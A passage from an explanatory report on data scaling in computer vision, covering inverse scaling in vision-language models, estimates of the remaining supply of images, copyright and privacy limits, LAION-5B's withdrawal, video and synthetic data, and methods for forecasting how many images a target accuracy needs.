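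Scores rose with more training images, compute and weights, then flattened on all eight sets. Adding images helped more than adding weights. Network design mattered a great deal when there were few training images, with a small network modelled on the brain's wiring doing well and Vision Transformers doing badly. With more training, the designs' scores converged, and DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP performed similarly despite very different training sets.

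The test could still have registered improvement, because the scores flattened well below 1. One small Vision Transformer averaged 0.529. Training it further on brain recordings raised that to 0.535 but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The largest gains came from fitting the linear formula to more recordings, without changing the network. On four of the eight sets, the fitted curves suggest that enough recordings would bring the score to 1. Part of the apparent failure is therefore a shortage of brain data, but adding ordinary photographs to pretraining has clearly stopped helping.

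### When larger models do worse

The next test concerns models that answer questions about images. Researchers say that a task shows inverse scaling when larger models do worse on it than smaller ones. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks in *On the Limits of Scale*, published in October. They gave 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks to 19 open models from four families, with between about one billion and 241 billion weights. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on each type of question:

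1. Count the questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong.
2. Subtract the questions that the larger model got right and the smaller one got wrong.
3. Record a case of inverse scaling if the difference is at least five, on a type with at least 20 questions.

Inverse scaling appeared in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all comparisons. When only the smallest and largest models of a family were compared, the smaller one won by five or more in 9 of 666 comparisons. Inverse scaling mostly consists of dips between the smallest and largest models, and 87% of the affected curves fell in some places and rose in others.

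Some of the 375 cases are probably noise, since only 133 pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. If size made no difference, chance could produce up to about 520 significant results in 10,434 comparisons, though fewer here because the larger model is usually better. The strongest cases are not due to chance. On a jigsaw task, where the model picks the piece that completes a picture, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion weights and 60% with 30 billion. Thirteen types of question showed the effect in at least three of the four model families. Five of them come from BLINK, a benchmark of visual judgements such as comparing two views of one scene.

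Saxena and colleagues offer hypotheses but don't prove a cause. Larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong answers, or their extra training data may contain biases that hurt particular skills. Some of the large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each input, such as the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, which uses about 3 billion at a time. Excluding such models still left 193 cases. Models in one family can also differ in their vision encoder and training data, so the study doesn't establish that size alone is the cause.

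Asking the models to reason step by step removed much of the effect. The smaller model's typical lead fell from eight questions to zero, and the larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. But 96 cases remained, and the effect shrank partly because smaller models did worse when they reasoned.

### Counting and other basic perception

Alibaba's own figures for Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, show the same thing on simple tasks. Saxena and colleagues point out that Alibaba published these scores without comment:

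| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a photograph (CountBench) | 88.4% (2 billion weights) | 80.5% (8 billion) |
| Visual judgements, including spatial relations (BLINK) | 69.1% (8 billion) | 67.3% (32 billion) |
| Simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap (VLMs-Are-Blind) | 87.0% (32 billion) | 80.4% (235 billion) |

All of these tests still leave room for improvement, so the flat or falling scores reflect the models' limits. The figures are for open models that newer ones have since surpassed. Saxena and colleagues left out closed models, such as OpenAI's, because their sizes are unknown.

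Size clearly did not make the difference on these tasks, though asking for step-by-step reasoning made some difference. None of these comparisons changed only the training images. The closest evidence on the effect of images is that Web-SSL got better at reading charts after training on selected pictures of charts and documents. An extra loss term in training remedied DINOv3's decline at outlining objects.

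## The remaining supply of images and forecasts of progress

Adding images still improves some results, mostly on rare things, so forecasts of progress depend partly on how many more images researchers can add. Google's largest experiment used 100 billion images.

### How many images exist

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, built it mainly from what people post each year:

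1. They counted each second of a YouTube video as one image and assumed that 10% to 50% of the uploaded hours contain usable pictures. That gave 120 to 620 billion images for 2022.
2. In 2015, people shared about 3.2 billion pictures a day on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. The team guessed that this had grown to between 5 and 20 billion, and that people shared each picture 5 to 15 times. That gave 170 billion to one trillion different images a year.
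3. They assumed that yearly output had grown in step with the number of internet users, and added up the years.

One calculation gave a total of 9.5 trillion images, and a second, based on a commercial research firm's figures, gave only 1.3 trillion. The combined estimate had a median of 4.4 trillion, growing by about 8% a year. The paper gives a range of 8.1 to 23 trillion, which does not contain this median. The lower end is probably ten times too high, since 0.81 trillion would put the median in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

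*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 update from Epoch AI, estimates the supply at about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, with a high estimate of 40 trillion for the two together. Epoch AI got the video figure by multiplying some 14 billion YouTube videos by an average length of about ten minutes, and based the image figure on an estimate that people take around a trillion photographs a year. A program that downloads web pages could reach far fewer images, because many photographs never leave a phone and the 2022 count included pictures sent privately on WhatsApp.

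| Pool | Raw size | Kept for training | Raw size as a share of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, the public pool behind DataComp | 12.8 billion | 1.4 billion with the best filter | 0.1% |
| Instagram images behind DINOv3 | 17 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.2% |
| Google's WebLI-100B | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1% |
| Facebook and Instagram images and videos behind Xray-Visual | over 100 billion | 10 to 15 billion image-text pairs, 5 to 10 billion videos | 1% |

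A supply of ten trillion images would be 100 times Google's set, enough for two more tenfold increases, while 0.8 trillion would allow less than one. Selecting images for training reduces the usable supply further. Siméoni and colleagues kept a tenth of their pool for DINOv3, and at that rate ten trillion images would yield one trillion.

### When training could use them up

Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of training sets in two ways. The first continued the past trend, in which the largest vision sets doubled about every 41.5 months. The second started from forecasts of computing power and assumed, as research on language models suggested, that the best number of examples grows with the square root of the computing used, so a hundred times the computing calls for ten times the images. Training sets would exhaust the supply of images in 2046 under the first projection (90%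 range 2037 to 2063) and in 2039 under the second (2032 to 2050).

Extrapolating the trend doesn't reproduce the 2046 forecast. The largest dataset in 2022 had three billion images, and doubling that every 41.5 months gives only about 370 billion by 2046. Villalobos and colleagues say that a few unusually large recent datasets made their projection very uncertain, and these may also have made the forecast date earlier. Growth has been much faster than the trend. Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion images in 2025, a size the trend would have reached around 2040.

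In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of their work, Villalobos and colleagues advise treating their image figures as lower bounds because they spent less time on them than on text. They polled colleagues to estimate the chance that a lack of data will significantly slow AI by 2040, and put it at about 20%. That estimate covers all of machine learning, not just computer vision.

Language models could use up images faster than vision networks would. Epoch AI estimates that each image or second of video may be equivalent to about 22 tokens, the word-sized pieces that language models process. At that rate, all images and videos come to about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text on the indexed web. Companies that run short of text would have a reason to train on far more images. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that training data can keep growing to 2030.

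### Who can use the images

Meta built the training pools for DINOv3 and Xray-Visual from public posts on its own platforms. Other companies have no comparable access to Instagram, so an estimate of all the world's images overstates how many any one of them can train on.

Researchers outside the large companies rely on public collections, which usually contain web addresses and texts but no pictures, so each user has to download the images from the original sites. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried 128 million addresses from CommonPool, which Gadre and colleagues had released in 2023, and retrieved 98.3 million images, or 77%. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tried were already dead.

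Older web addresses are much less likely to still work, at least for text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) tried to download German academic web pages again in August 2026 and recovered 75% of those archived in June 2025, but 19% of those archived in February 2013. A company that saved its own copies still has the images, while an outside team trying to repeat an experiment gets a different and smaller set.

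Lee and colleagues also looked for signs that owners did not want their images used. Fifty web domains supply about 45% of the images with English captions, and 60% of the images from those domains come from sites whose terms forbid scraping. Some 2.6% of the English pairs, or about 122 million in the full collection, had a copyright notice in the caption, image or file metadata. The team checked 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 11%.

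Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the programs that may visit. Of the images from sites whose file mentions OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that banned it completely. But the standard program for downloading CommonPool doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so these bans don't stop it.

These figures do not show how many images are legally unavailable for training. Lee and colleagues note that American judges had accepted training on copyrighted works as fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, while disputes continued over copies from pirated sources. Both cases concerned books. Legal limits would have a modest effect on quantity in any case. Dropping every image from the top fifty domains that forbid downloading would remove about 27% of the English images. Even losing half of all images is less than a third of a tenfold reduction on a logarithmic scale.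 A ban could still greatly reduce accuracy on particular subjects if most pictures of them are on a few sites.

Privacy law also constrains the supply of images. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and estimate that it contains at least 136,000 images of CVs. Gadre and colleagues had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. CLIP networks trained with and without the blurring performed about equally well, so hiding faces seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but finding them all is difficult.

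Using only copyright-free images would avoid much of the legal risk but leave very few. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a set of about 12 million such images, with about 25 million more in reserve. Together they are about 0.3% the size of CommonPool.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion image links with their texts, was the largest public collection of its kind when it appeared in 2022. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of its links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, withdrew it the same day.

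The repair took eight months. According to LAION (2024), child protection organisations supplied over 16 million digital fingerprints of illegal images and links. LAION compared these with the fingerprints it had computed for its own list in 2023, so nobody had to open the links. It removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and calls this an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. It also used a classifier and a keyword filter to remove another 65 million or 176 million suspicious entries, depending on the version.

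The new list, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5,526,641,167 pairs. The cleaning removed a small share of the data, but for eight months researchers had no official copy of the dataset used in many published scaling experiments. LAION also concluded that the best automatic filters could not guarantee a clean collection on their own.

### Video

Epoch AI counts a second of video as one image, but neighbouring seconds often show nearly the same scene. *LeVJEPA* (2026) reports a direct comparison of two ways to learn from the same videos with equal computing. One network learned from single frames with DINOv2's method, and the other learned from moving clips:

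| Training | ImageNet | Recognising actions from motion (Something-Something v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 53.8% | 16.9% |
| Video clips | 50.7% | 30.4% |

Training on video clips nearly doubled the score on motion and lowered the score on naming objects by three points. Both networks were small and trained only briefly, so their ImageNet scores are weak evidence of how large networks would perform. The experiment did not train a network on ordinary photographs, so it does not measure how many photographs would be as useful for training as one video frame.

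At a larger scale, Mishra and colleagues got 89.3% on ImageNet from their network trained on images alone and 88.1% from one trained on images and videos together, though the joint network was better at understanding video. Bolya and colleagues, however, found a gain on still images. After they fine-tuned their image network on up to 17 million videos with machine-written captions, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and by 1.6 on a set of photographs that other networks had got wrong. They did not compare this with adding 17 million newly captioned photographs, so part of the gain may come from the captions.

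Training on video may not be necessary for most video tasks. *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models*, from May 2026, reports that networks pretrained on images matched or beat a video-trained one on most tests. The video-trained network did better only at tracking points through a scene, where it scored at most 3.3 points higher.

### Synthetic images and captions

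Software can also generate training data. Epoch AI argues that this works best when checking an example is easier than producing it, as with computer code that can be tested. It roughly estimates that generating the data would take about as much computing as training on it, doubling the total computing needed. Images of rare things are a hard case because Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators often draw them wrongly, and checking them is difficult too. Checking a generated image of a wormsnake, for example, takes a person or program that can already recognize one.

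Emam and colleagues' synthetic street scenes, described earlier, helped when mixed with real images but failed without them. In the 2026 Xray-Visual project, Mishra and colleagues had a model write captions for real videos. Compared with users' own captions, these made the network significantly better at matching videos with text but worse at classifying videos. The team blamed repetitive phrasing, which it found in about 3% of the captions, and used a language model to reword them. Better text can thus make existing images more useful for training, though it adds no new objects to them.

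Synthetic images will also enter web collections without anyone choosing them. In a result published on 3 December 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, American adults correctly identified AI-made images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 71% for early versions of the generator Midjourney. LAION-5B used web pages archived up to September 2022, before such pictures were common. A future crawl may look larger partly because it contains images from generators trained on earlier crawls.

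### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Some forecasters look at when datasets appear instead of how large they are. In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge, that high-quality datasets may limit progress in AI more than algorithms do. He compared six well-known advances with the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each:

| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
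|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Chess, Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Translation, Google, 2005 | 17 | under 1 |
| The quiz show Jeopardy!, Watson, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Naming objects, GoogLeNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Atari games, DeepMind, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

When a breakthrough came, the algorithm behind it was on average about 18 years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that useful algorithms often sit unused in the literature until the right data is available, and that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

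Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and the result depends on how one dates an algorithm. GoogLeNet was a variant of a 25-year-old kind of network, but its own design was new in 2014, and using that date makes the algorithm younger than the dataset. Teams also often collect data for the project that succeeds, as Google did for translation, so the dataset looks recent even if a lack of data wasn't the main obstacle. The comparison also leaves out computing power.

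Since 2016, new vision methods have mostly not had to wait long for data. CLIP fits Wissner-Gross's hypothesis fairly well, since Joulin and colleagues had trained networks on photo captions about five years earlier and its 400 million image-text pairs were new. DINOv2 and DINOv3 each combined a method about two years old with a newly selected set of images, though DINOv3 also needed a new loss to keep its dense features. JEM did the reverse, combining a new method with images chosen by a three-year-old procedure. Most of these networks are Vision Transformers, a design that appeared in 2020, after Wissner-Gross wrote.

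His emphasis on quality has held up better than his timing. DataComp's best filter added seven points with the same network and the same amount of training. That result supports choosing images well, but not forecasts based on the number of images. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that extra images explain at most 28% of the gains on ImageNet supports the same conclusion.

### Estimating how many images a target needs

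A forecaster can also start from a target accuracy and work back to the number of images. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues tested this approach in the 2022 study mentioned earlier. It has three steps:

1. Train the same network on several subsets of the images already available, and measure the accuracy each time.
2. Fit a curve to the results.
3. Solve the curve for the number of images at which it reaches the target.

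In their ImageNet example, the estimates were off by 13% to 34%. An engineer can reduce such errors by collecting some of the missing images, training again and refitting the curve, but someone forecasting the next decade can't, because the images and computing power aren't available yet.

The errors become far larger close to the floor of the curve. For a power law with a ceiling, the number of images needed is

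n = n₀ × [(E₀ − e) ÷ (E − e)]^(1/c)

where n₀ is the number of images used so far, E₀ the present error, E the target, e the floor and c the exponent. Wang and colleagues' largest network had an ImageNet error of 24.9% after 100 billion images, with a fitted floor of 23.3% and an exponent of 0.52. Suppose the target is 24%, and the true floor may be half a point higher or lower than the fitted one:

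| Floor | Images needed for 24% error |
|---|---|
| 22.8% | 290 billion |
| 23.3%, as fitted | 490 billion |
| 23.8% | 2.7 trillion |

A half-point uncertainty in the floor changes the number of images needed to reach 24% by a factor of nine. The smallest number is three times as many as Google has already used, and the largest exceeds the low estimates of all the images that exist. The calculation also holds the exponent and the network fixed, but a larger network would probably need fewer images.

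### What another tenfold increase would add

The available experiments support rough estimates for the next tenfold increase, to about a trillion images:

| Task | Closest measurement of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| Common objects | ImageNet error fell by 0.7 points from 10 to 100 billion images |
| Rare things | Error on seven rare languages fell by 2.8 points over the same step |
| Fine detail | Segmentation rose by 1.1 points and depth error fell by 9% from 14 to 140 million images |

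Google's results suggest that adding more images alone would improve performance on common objects by between zero and about one point. Larger networks or better image selection might improve it more.

The range is much wider for rare things. In Google's last step, finding Telugu captions improved by nearly eight points, while naming household objects from many countries hardly improved. Udandarao and colleagues' comparison between concepts suggests a gain of four to nine points for each tenfold increase in examples, if the next images contain as many examples of a rare concept as the last ones did. A forecast for a single object is even less certain, because their trend line describes averages over hundreds of concepts.

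Performance on fine detail is the hardest to forecast, because the closest measurement stops at 140 million images and comes from a single method. Longer training can lower these scores, as it did for Fan and colleagues' largest network, and DINOv3's team fixed a similar decline with a new loss, not with more images. A tenfold larger training set would therefore not guarantee better outlines and depth estimates.
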